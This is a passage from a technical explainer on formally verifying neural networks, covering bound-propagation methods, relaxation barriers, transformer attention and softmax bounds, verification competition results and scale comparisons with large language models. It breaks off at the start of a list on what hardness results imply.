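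Some graph networks also add up the numbers of all vertices and pass the total to each vertex, which is called a global readout. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a counterexample becomes NEXPTIME-complete with such a readout. The branches are no longer independent, because they all have to be consistent with the same total. If the number of vertices is limited, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for transformers with a limited number of tokens.

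## Over-approximation: bounding the reachable set from outside

A verifier can avoid listing linear regions by computing an over-approximation of the reachable set. It returns "true" if this larger set contains no forbidden output and "unknown" otherwise. The verifier is sound but incomplete, which allows it to run in polynomial time.

Most methods of this kind work layer by layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that the set computed for each layer must contain everything the layer can produce from the previous set. If every step meets this condition, the final set contains every output of the network.

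The small network from before shows how the methods differ. It computes z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its exact reachable set is [0, 2], and the safety property is that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If the input intervals to an affine layer A·v + b have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output intervals have midpoints A·c + b and half-widths |A|·r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The calculation takes about twice as long as running the network once.

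In the example, z1 and z2 have midpoint 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so both range over [−2, 2]. Both h1 and h2 then lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. The bound is loose because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1, while h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x2.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of such shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of affine formulas with common generators, which are symbols e1, e2, … that can each take any value in [−1, 1]. Each neuron has its own formula. For example, a neuron with the formula 3 + 2·e1 − e2 has the range [0, 6], which is 3 plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A zonotope is thus a star set whose only constraint is that each generator stays in [−1, 1], and finding a range requires no linear programming.

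Affine layers are exact. ReLU is also exact for a stable neuron, one that is on for the whole input set or off for the whole input set. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the usual rule is

h = λ·z + μ + μ·e, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λ·l/2,

where e is a new generator. This formula describes a band of constant height that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u.

In the example, z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = μ = 1/2. The sum of the two outputs is

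y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2,

which ranges over [−1, 3]. The generator e2, which stands for x2, has cancelled out, and that lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound, because the band includes negative values that ReLU never takes.

Each unstable neuron adds a generator, and at each layer the analysis multiplies the weight matrix by the coefficients of all the generators so far. With 1,000 generators, that takes about as long as running the network 1,000 times.

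### Linear bounds with back-substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical, bound each unstable neuron by two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards:

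1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Substitute the affine formulas for the pre-activations, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, and take the maximum over the input set.

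On [−2, 2] the upper line is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower bound, α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2. The best slope depends on the network and the property, so a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent. The optimization can stop at any time because every choice of slopes gives a sound bound.

One backward pass takes about as long as running the network. But drawing the lines requires l and u for every unstable neuron, and computing those takes additional backward passes.

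A verifier can also keep both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line. The three lines form a triangle, and linear programming finds the best bound they allow. Antal and colleagues use this triangle relaxation in a faster version of the star method. For each unstable neuron, their version adds a coefficient and three constraints instead of splitting the star in two.

| Method | Bounds on y | Rough number of steps for ℓ layers of n neurons |
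| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | ℓ·n² |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | up to ℓ²·n³ |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 | [0, 3] | up to ℓ²·n³ |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 3] | linear programs with up to about ℓ·n variables |
| Exact reachable set | [0, 2] | exponential in the worst case |

None of the four approximate methods proves that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. An obvious way to split is to choose an unstable neuron and treat "on" and "off" as two cases. In the example, splitting on z1 gives:

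- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is 3 at (1, 1). This case needs another split.
  - If also z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2.
  - If also z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

Three cases are therefore enough to prove the property, whereas the exact method needed all four activation patterns. The number of cases depends on the margin. For example, proving that y never exceeds 3 requires no split.

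Verifiers also use the bounds to look for inputs that violate a property. Suppose the property were that y never exceeds 1.5. The bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, and running the network on (1, 0) gives y = 2, which disproves the property.

Each case adds a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0, which plain back-substitution ignores. In the last case above, back-substitution would give y = 2·x1 ≥ −2, although y is never negative. β-CROWN uses these constraints by adding non-negative multipliers β1 and β2. Since z1 and z2 are non-negative in this case, subtracting β1·z1 + β2·z2 from y cannot increase it, so any lower bound on the difference is also a lower bound on y. With β1 = β2 = 1, the difference is 0, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 0.

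Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can keep splitting. Once it has split on every unstable neuron, the network is affine in each case, and a linear program finds the exact maximum. With s unstable neurons there can be 2^s cases, so the worst case is still exponential. Better bounds can't keep the list of cases short for every safe network unless NP equals coNP, because a short list would be a short proof of safety.

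A verifier can also split input ranges. In the example, it can first split x1 at 0 and then, for x1 ≥ 0, split x2 at 0. This also takes three cases, two of which give a bound of exactly 2.5. Halving input ranges works well with five inputs, but with 784 pixels, halving every range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

### What the strongest verifiers combine

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes descriptions of the leading tools written by their developers. Nearly all of these tools combine a fast outer bound with some kind of splitting.

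The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds with optimised slopes on a graphics processor and uses branch and bound with the multipliers described above. It tightens the bounds further with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, discards parts of a case that the verifier has already shown to be harmless. On one set of problems about the stability of control systems, it cut the total running time by more than half.

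NeuralSAT, which came second, adds clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. If the verifier finds, for example, that having neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off is enough to settle a case, it records this combination and skips every later case that contains it. PyRAT, in third place, uses several kinds of zonotope. It splits inputs for small problems and ReLU neurons for larger networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

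In the example, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3, which is the best that the triangles allow. At the input (1, 0), z1 = z2 = 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. Spending more computing time on the same linear program would not tighten the bound.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the fast verifiers of the time, which treated each neuron separately, all fit into one framework whose best possible bound comes from a linear program. Computing this bound for image classifiers took more than 22 CPU-years. It was not much better than the fast verifiers' bounds, and a large gap remained between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the upper bound on robustness that attacks gave.

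Baader and colleagues later proved that no ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers, however large, gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. For example, the maximum can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs range over [0, 1], the relaxation gives this network an upper bound of 1.5, although its largest output is 1.

One way past the barrier is to look at more than the neuron's weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time but includes constraints on the separate inputs to its weighted sum. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so

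h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splitting.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons together. The tightest convex set for the pair (h1, h2) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). One of its constraints is h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which also gives y ≤ 2. However, Antal and colleagues point out that such relaxations often need exponentially many constraints.

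Even an ideal multi-neuron relaxation is incomplete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the best relaxation that handles each layer as a whole. A version of one of their examples has a single input x in [−1, 1], a first hidden layer with

u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x),

and an output |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1/2|, which takes four more ReLU neurons. As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves along a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). On this path the output is never below 1/2. But any convex set that contains the path also contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, 1/2), where the output is 0. The relaxation therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 500 and leaves the relaxation's bound at 0 or less, so the error can be as large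 as one likes.

A relaxation that covers several layers at once would solve this example. Mao and colleagues prove that it still fails on other networks, even if it covers 99% of the layers, because one can insert layers that do nothing between the two parts of the example. Only a relaxation of all the layers together is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

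They also compare how many cases branch and bound needs to find exact bounds if it splits neurons in the worst order. With the ideal layer-by-layer relaxation, branch and bound never needs more cases than with a single-neuron relaxation, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. It is faster overall only if this saving outweighs the extra time each bound takes.

### Why the error grows with depth

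Mao and colleagues' example shows one reason errors build up. Once the relaxation has added the impossible point (1, 1/2) to the first layer's set, the analysis carries it through every later layer as if it were reachable. Constraints on later layers can't remove it, because each layer's set has to account for every point in the set before it.

Another reason is that the height of the triangle depends on the bounds l and u. At z = 0, the upper line is too high by −u·l/(u − l), which is 1 for [−2, 2] and 2 for [−4, 4]. Looser bounds in one layer therefore cause a larger error in the next. They can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If a neuron's true range is [1, 3], ReLU leaves its input unchanged and needs no approximation, but a verifier that has computed the bounds [−1, 5] has to use the triangle.

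Interval bounds can get looser with depth even without ReLU. Suppose every layer maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b). Two layers together double both numbers, so inputs in [−1, 1] end up in [−2, 2]. Interval propagation doubles the range at each layer and gives [−4, 4]. After 20 such layers, its bounds are 1,024 times too wide. Zonotopes and back-substitution are exact here because they combine the layers' formulas before taking ranges.

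### Training a network to be verifiable

A bound can be looser for one network than for another that computes the same function. In the small network, replacing the output y with 2 − ReLU(2 − y) doesn't change the output for any allowed input, because y never exceeds 2. But it does change the result of interval propagation, which gives [0, 4] for y, then [−2, 2] for 2 − y, [0, 2] for ReLU(2 − y), and the exact range [0, 2] for the new output. Mao and colleagues use the same kind of clipping to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which their layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction uses the exact bounds, so it doesn't help find them.

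Certified training trains a network to be easier to verify. For each training example, it computes an outer bound on the network's output over a small box around the example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss that the bound allows, instead of the loss on the example itself. This favours networks for which the bound is tight, so a fast verifier can prove robustness for many more inputs.

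The drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Baader and colleagues report that all the best methods at the time of their paper used interval bounds, which restrict a network so strongly that its accuracy drops severely. The signs of the weights help explain why. If all weights are non-negative, interval bounds are exact, because the largest inputs always produce the largest output. But such a network can only compute functions that never decrease when an input increases. When an input affects the output through both positive and negative paths, as x2 does in the small network, intervals lose precision. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], they give an upper bound of 2 instead of 1.

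Baader and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval. They also cite a proof that, for any continuous function on a bounded set, some network approximates both the function and its interval bounds arbitrarily closely. So networks that are both accurate and easy to verify exist in principle, but training has to find them.

In experiments, training with linear bounds or the triangle relaxation has usually worked less well than training with intervals, even though intervals give looser bounds. According to Baader and colleagues, Jovanović and others traced this to the optimisation. With tighter relaxations, the worst-case loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, or it depends on the weights in a more complicated way, so gradient descent has trouble reducing it. It is not known whether better optimisation would recover the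 lost accuracy. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, which nobody had tried when they wrote.

### Products in attention

In a feed-forward network, each weighted sum multiplies unknown values by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies unknown values by each other, since each score is a sum of products q·k of query and key entries, which both depend on the input. The input set usually consists of slight changes to the word vectors rather than different texts.

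If q lies in [q⁻, q⁺] and k in [k⁻, k⁺], then (q − q⁻)·(k⁺ − k) is never negative. Multiplying this out gives the upper bound

q·k ≤ k⁺·q + q⁻·k − q⁻·k⁺.

The right-hand side is a plane, so back-substitution can use it like the upper line of a ReLU neuron. Starting from (q⁺ − q)·(k − k⁻) instead gives another plane:

q·k ≤ k⁻·q + q⁺·k − q⁺·k⁻.

Two lower planes follow in the same way. For q and k in [−1, 1], the upper planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1; the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is still −1 and the two planes' values swap.

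The leading earlier verifier for transformers always used the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of two planes P1 and P2 equals

P1 − ReLU(P1 − P2),

so a lower line α·z for this ReLU turns the expression into the mixture (1 − α)·P1 + α·P2. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, and gradient descent can search for good values, as in α-CROWN. In the example, α = 1/2 gives the flat bound q·k ≤ 1.

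They tested the method, called BuFFeT, on ten small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. For each of 140 tasks per model, they measured how far one word's vector could move before the verifier failed to prove that the classification stayed the same. The new bounds were hardly better than the old ones with one layer, but with six layers the optimised version could prove robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large. The advantage increases with depth because every layer starts from tighter ranges.

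*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first computes the products exactly using polynomial zonotopes, whose formulas can contain terms such as e1·e2 and e1². If q = k = e1, the product is e1², which ranges over [0, 1], while multiplying the intervals for q and k gives [−1, 1]. Multiplying two formulas with 100 terms each can produce 10,000 terms, so the method keeps the largest terms exactly and replaces the rest with intervals.

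### Softmax

Bounding each softmax weight separately ignores that the weights add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give the example of three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The ranges alone allow the second weight to be as large as the first, but the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3.

*Vertex-Softmax* finds the exact maximum or minimum of the weighted average that attention computes, when each score has its own range and the values are fixed. The extreme is always at a corner, where every score is at one end of its range. The average is largest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. After sorting K tokens by value, one only has to find where to switch from lowest to highest scores, which leaves K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K.

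Take three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose each score lies between 0 and ln 2, so that e^score lies between 1 and 2:

| Tokens with the high score | e^score for the three tokens | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| the one with value 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 5/4 |
| those with values 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 6/5 |
| all | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

The maximum is therefore 1.25. Bounding each weight separately would give it a range of [0.2, 0.5], so the upper bound on the average would be 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5.

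The method made a large difference on small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones. When every pixel could change by 0.03, ordinary CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified images, while CROWN with the exact softmax step did so for 77.8%. With all ten digits, the rates were only 0.1% and 1.2%. On some small attention blocks, the exact step also beat branch and bound, which had a limit of 600 seconds per problem. In one setting, the exact step proved 62.5% of the cases, taking less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound proved 50%.

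No method that uses only the separate score ranges and the values can do better than this. The remaining error comes from two dependencies that those ranges don't capture. The scores depend on the same words, so they can't all reach their extremes at once, and the values change along with the scores.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also rescale each vector between steps using layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. The division is difficult to bound because the numerator and the denominator depend on the same entries. If a verifier has only the ranges [−1, 1] for the numerator and [0.1, 2] for the standard deviation, it has to allow results between −10 and 10. Many experiments avoid the problem. For example, the standard models that Liu and colleagues tested subtract the mean but don't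 divide by the standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the squares of the d normalised entries add up to at most d, while the entries add up to 0. If one entry is t, the others add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). The absolute value of t is therefore at most √(d − 1) for any input. This prevents the bounds from growing without limit, but it is a weak constraint. With 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, it allows values up to 27.7, while a typical normalised entry is around 1.

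### Why looseness compounds in transformers

The error of the planes that bound q·k grows with the product of the two ranges. If q and k lie in [−1, 1], either upper plane is 1 too high at the centre. If they lie in [−2, 2], it is 4 too high. Doubling both ranges quadruples the error, whereas doubling the input range of a ReLU only doubles the error of its triangle.

Softmax then exponentiates the scores, which magnifies their uncertainty. If two scores are each known to be within 1 of the same number, the ratio of their weights can be anywhere between 0.14 and 7.4. If they are known only to within 5, the ratio can be anywhere between 0.00005 and 22,000, so the bounds place almost no restriction on which token receives the attention. The uncertain weights multiply the uncertain values, and the next layer uses the result to compute its own queries, keys and values.

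This explains why the bounds can fail suddenly. In the experiments with zeros and ones, a positive lower bound on the difference between the two class scores proves robustness. CROWN's average lower bound was 1.9 when each pixel could change by 0.02, −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. With the exact softmax step, the average fell only from 4.6 to −2.1.

Zhang and colleagues approximate several layers together by one affine function near the given input and add an error term. They have a proved formula for the error, but their experiments use a smaller value, estimated from sampled inputs and multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. An attack on 450 combinations of input and disturbance size found no counterexample, but sampling can miss the worst case, so the results for deeper layers are not strictly sound.

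Their results on which token gets the most attention in the first layer don't need this estimate. For one attention head of GPT-2, they proved for all 60 test prompts that this token stays the same if every entry of every word vector changes by at most 0.0005. For another head that earlier research had assigned the same role, they could prove this for only one prompt. By their estimate, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of what it takes to replace one word with another.

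Branch and bound can reduce these errors too, and α,β-CROWN supports splitting the ranges of products and other curved functions. Halving the range of q halves the error of the planes at the centre. But a curved function isn't affine on any piece, so some error remains after any finite number of splits, and the method is guaranteed to finish only if the property holds with some margin. There are also far more places to split. For a text of 128 tokens, one attention head with 64-dimensional queries and keys computes about a million products (128 · 128 · 64) just for its scores. A model with 12 layers of 12 such heads computes about 150 million.

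## How large a network has been verified

The largest network in the yearly verification competition has 138 million parameters, but each proof about it covers only small changes to a single photo. Verifiers have also handled much broader input sets, mostly for networks with only a few inputs. Parameter counts are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the input set.

### The 2025 competition

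VNN-COMP runs all tools on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. That year's competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and nine extended ones. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and these limits can total at most six hours per benchmark.

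According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%, on a machine with one graphics card. On the extended benchmarks it solved 606 of 749, or 81%. Small networks count heavily in these totals, since one benchmark whose networks have 128 hidden neurons each contributes 1,080 of the regular problems. All 124 regular problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve were about image classifiers.

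| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, classifies photos | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one photo, from a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators joined to a checker | 0.5–68 million | 5 | small ranges | 21 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the whole square [−2, 2]² | 32 of 32 |
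| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to one image | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | broad ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |

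The time limit was 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu problem, 100 seconds for a vision transformer problem, and an average of 20 minutes for a VGG16 problem.

The shares in the last column are not directly comparable. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve, leaving only the harder ones.

Some of the verification problems for VGG16 change very little of the input photo, which partly explains a result that looks surprising next to those for much smaller classifiers. VGG16's first layer has 64 neurons at each of 224 · 224 positions, or 3.2 million in total, but each neuron takes input from only a 3-by-3 patch of the photo. Changing one pixel therefore affects at most 9 · 64 = 576 neurons in the first layer and 25 · 64 = 1,600 in the second. The other neurons in these layers keep fixed values, so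 the verifier can treat them as constants.

One benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas turned into networks, much as in the NP-hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half of them have no satisfying assignment. Three tools solved all 100 problems. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, so the tools can't have tried them one by one. But these are random formulas of moderate size, and they may not be hard.

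### Wrong answers

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, they discover the error only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Deciding whether a counterexample was valid was difficult in the 2025 competition, because rounding could make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice. They counted 62 wrong answers on the regular benchmarks when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth. They counted none for α,β-CROWN under either rule.

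SobolBox, which samples inputs and is not claimed to be sound, gave 437 of the 495 wrong answers. NNV gave 19, all on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. It answered "true" for 190 of those 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of the 190 answers had to be wrong. On larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Under the exact rule, NNV lost no points for them and came first on that benchmark.

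Another benchmark tests soundness directly, using 50 problems with counterexamples designed to be hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly answered "true" for 12 and CORA for 18, although both use methods that are sound in theory. As a long-term goal, Kaulen and colleagues propose requiring tools to supply a checkable proof with every "true" answer.

### The 2026 competition

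*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second. VGG16 was still the largest network, and the vision transformer benchmark used the same two models as before.

The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples, whose inputs must now satisfy the specification exactly. If a counterexample's output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that produced it still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that returned "true".

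A new benchmark comes from a larger experiment with α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, all products of certified training. With 10,000 test images per network and 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs hit the time limit, or 5%. Two of the networks had the same design and were tested on the same dataset, but with different allowed changes:

| Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct with a robustness proof | Runs that hit the time limit |
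| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The larger input set led to fewer timeouts, presumably because training for larger changes makes a network easier to verify. The network trained for larger changes was also much less accurate. A wider version of the network in the first row reached 85.4% accuracy, but 14.3% of its runs timed out.

### Controllers in closed loops

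A separate yearly comparison, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that control a machine, such as a car or a drone. The tools must bound the state of the whole system over many rounds of control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. No network has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The input set is a box of starting states, and a typical property is that the system avoids an obstacle or reaches a goal region in time.

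CORA settled 21 of the 23 problems it tried, 14 by proving the property and 7 by finding a violation. One of the 14 proofs covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies, because CORA succeeded only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original size. In that benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with a new command every 0.02 seconds. This makes 500 rounds, each of which can add to the error in the bounds.

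The tools also differ greatly on the same problem. For a drone with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Its controller has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft looks stable in simulation, but CORA's bounds on the reachable states grow until they are useless. JuliaReach can prove that the spacecraft obeys the limit if the range of starting speeds is halved.

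Training can matter more than size for verification. Two controllers for a small robot have the same layers, but one was trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for that controller and 412 seconds for the ordinary one. Overall, Sasaki and colleagues report that essentially the same problems were solved and unsolved as in 2025.

### Quantised networks

The 6-bit network of Henzinger and colleagues, with its 52,650 parameters, has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Besides the handwritten digits, they also trained and tested it on small pictures of clothing. The table gives the share of problems solved for each allowed change:

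| Largest change per pixel | Digits, new method | Digits, best earlier method | Clothing, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 20.2% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 2.1% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 1.0% | 40.9% |

Much of the improvement came from a simple over-approximation. Before calling the solver, the new method computes an interval for every neuron and removes the cases of the activation function that can't occur. It solved 318 of the 391 digit problems with every technique enabled, but only 107 without the interval analysis.

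VNN-COMP has since included much larger, extremely low-precision networks. Its traffic-sign classifiers store nearly all their weights as 1 or −1, and the largest has about 1.8 million parameters, 34 times as many as the 6-bit network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of the 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. These results show that attacks scale to networks of this size, but they include no safety proof for one.

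### Transformers

The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a value that depends on the input and is difficult to verify, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics at inference. The tokens are square patches of a 32-by-32 image.

The image-generator benchmark also contains vision transformers, in networks with at least 500,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 21 of its problems. These networks are at least six times as large as the other two, but only five numbers vary: the distance to a car in the generated picture and four numbers that control the surroundings.

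The proofs about text models concern either small classifiers or a small part of a larger model:

| Transformer | Layers | Tokens | Property | Input set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 2 | 4 patches | the classification stays the same | each colour value of one image changes by at most 1/255 |
| Vision transformer, 8-pixel patches | 3 | 16 patches | the same | the same |
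| Review classifiers of Liu and colleagues | up to 6 | one review | the same | one word's vector moves slightly |
| Smallest GPT-2, studied by Zhang and colleagues | first of 12 | one prompt | the same token gets the most attention in one head | each entry of every word vector changes by at most 0.0005 |

Each of the four input sets is a small neighbourhood of one example. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, but the result for it does not cover the model's output.

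One VNN-COMP benchmark uses questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, which is then reduced to 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides what kind of question it is. The input set is the smallest box that contains the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, and the property was false in 647 of them. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its input.

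### Beside a large language model

We can compare network sizes by counting the neurons that apply an activation function and the attention scores that go into a softmax. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons and no attention.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is easy to compare because all its layers have the same shape. Each of its 126 layers has 53,248 feed-forward units and 128 attention heads, so the model has 126 · 53,248, or about 6.7 million, feed-forward units per token. That is about half as many units as VGG16 has for one photo.

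With 1,000 tokens, the number of feed-forward units rises to 6.7 billion. Each token also attends to itself and all earlier tokens, which makes 500,500 pairs. Every head in every layer computes a score for each pair, for a total of 8.1 billion scores.

| Network and input | Units with an activation function | Attention scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, one encounter | 300 | 0 |
| VGG16, one photo | 13.6 million | 0 |
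| Vision transformer, 16 patches | – | about 2,300 |
| Smallest GPT-2, 1,000 tokens | 37 million | 72 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 1,000 tokens | 6.7 billion | 8.1 billion |

Llama is much larger than the largest networks in VNN-COMP, with about 500 times as many units as VGG16 and 3.5 million times as many attention scores as the vision transformer. Each of Llama's scores is a sum of 128 products of unknown numbers, so the scores alone require about a trillion such products.

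### Number of units

If any sound bound will do, the number of units is mainly an engineering problem. Interval bounds remain quick to compute even for a model of this size. Linear bounds need extra backward passes to find the ranges of unstable units and scores, which could mean about 20 billion passes for Llama with 1,000 tokens. A full pass takes roughly 8 · 10^14 operations, and a pass that starts in the middle of the network takes about half of that. The total is around 10^25 operations, not far below the 3.8 · 10^25 that Meta reports for training the model. This rough estimate is for one bound around one prompt, and that bound would probably be too loose to prove anything.

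The NP-hardness theorem applies to exact answers, but only in the worst case, and size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes both original networks and rewritten versions that compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the benchmark's problems, and no other tool solved more than 35%.

### Type of operation

With finite precision and a fixed window, attention doesn't put exact verification in a harder complexity class than ReLU does. This part of the gap comes from loose bounds on products and softmax, and it is mostly an engineering problem, since better bounds have already helped considerably.

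### Size of the input set

The theorems best explain why the size of the input set matters. If the set is so small that no ReLU neuron switches on or off within it, a single linear program decides reachability. Each neuron that can switch, called an unstable neuron, can double the number of linear programs, and a larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable. The NP-hardness proof uses this by letting every input range over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

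For text, the sets of inputs of practical interest are also very different from the small boxes in today's proofs. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^5107 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The vectors that represent tokens are separate points, so a box large enough to contain many of them also contains a great many vectors that represent no token. A verifier that uses such a box has to prove the property for those vectors too. If it uses a small box around each prompt instead, it needs a separate proof for every prompt.

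## What the hardness results imply for large models

People often get from the hardness theorems to a conclusion about language models in four steps:

1. Exact verification of neural networks is hard in the worst case.
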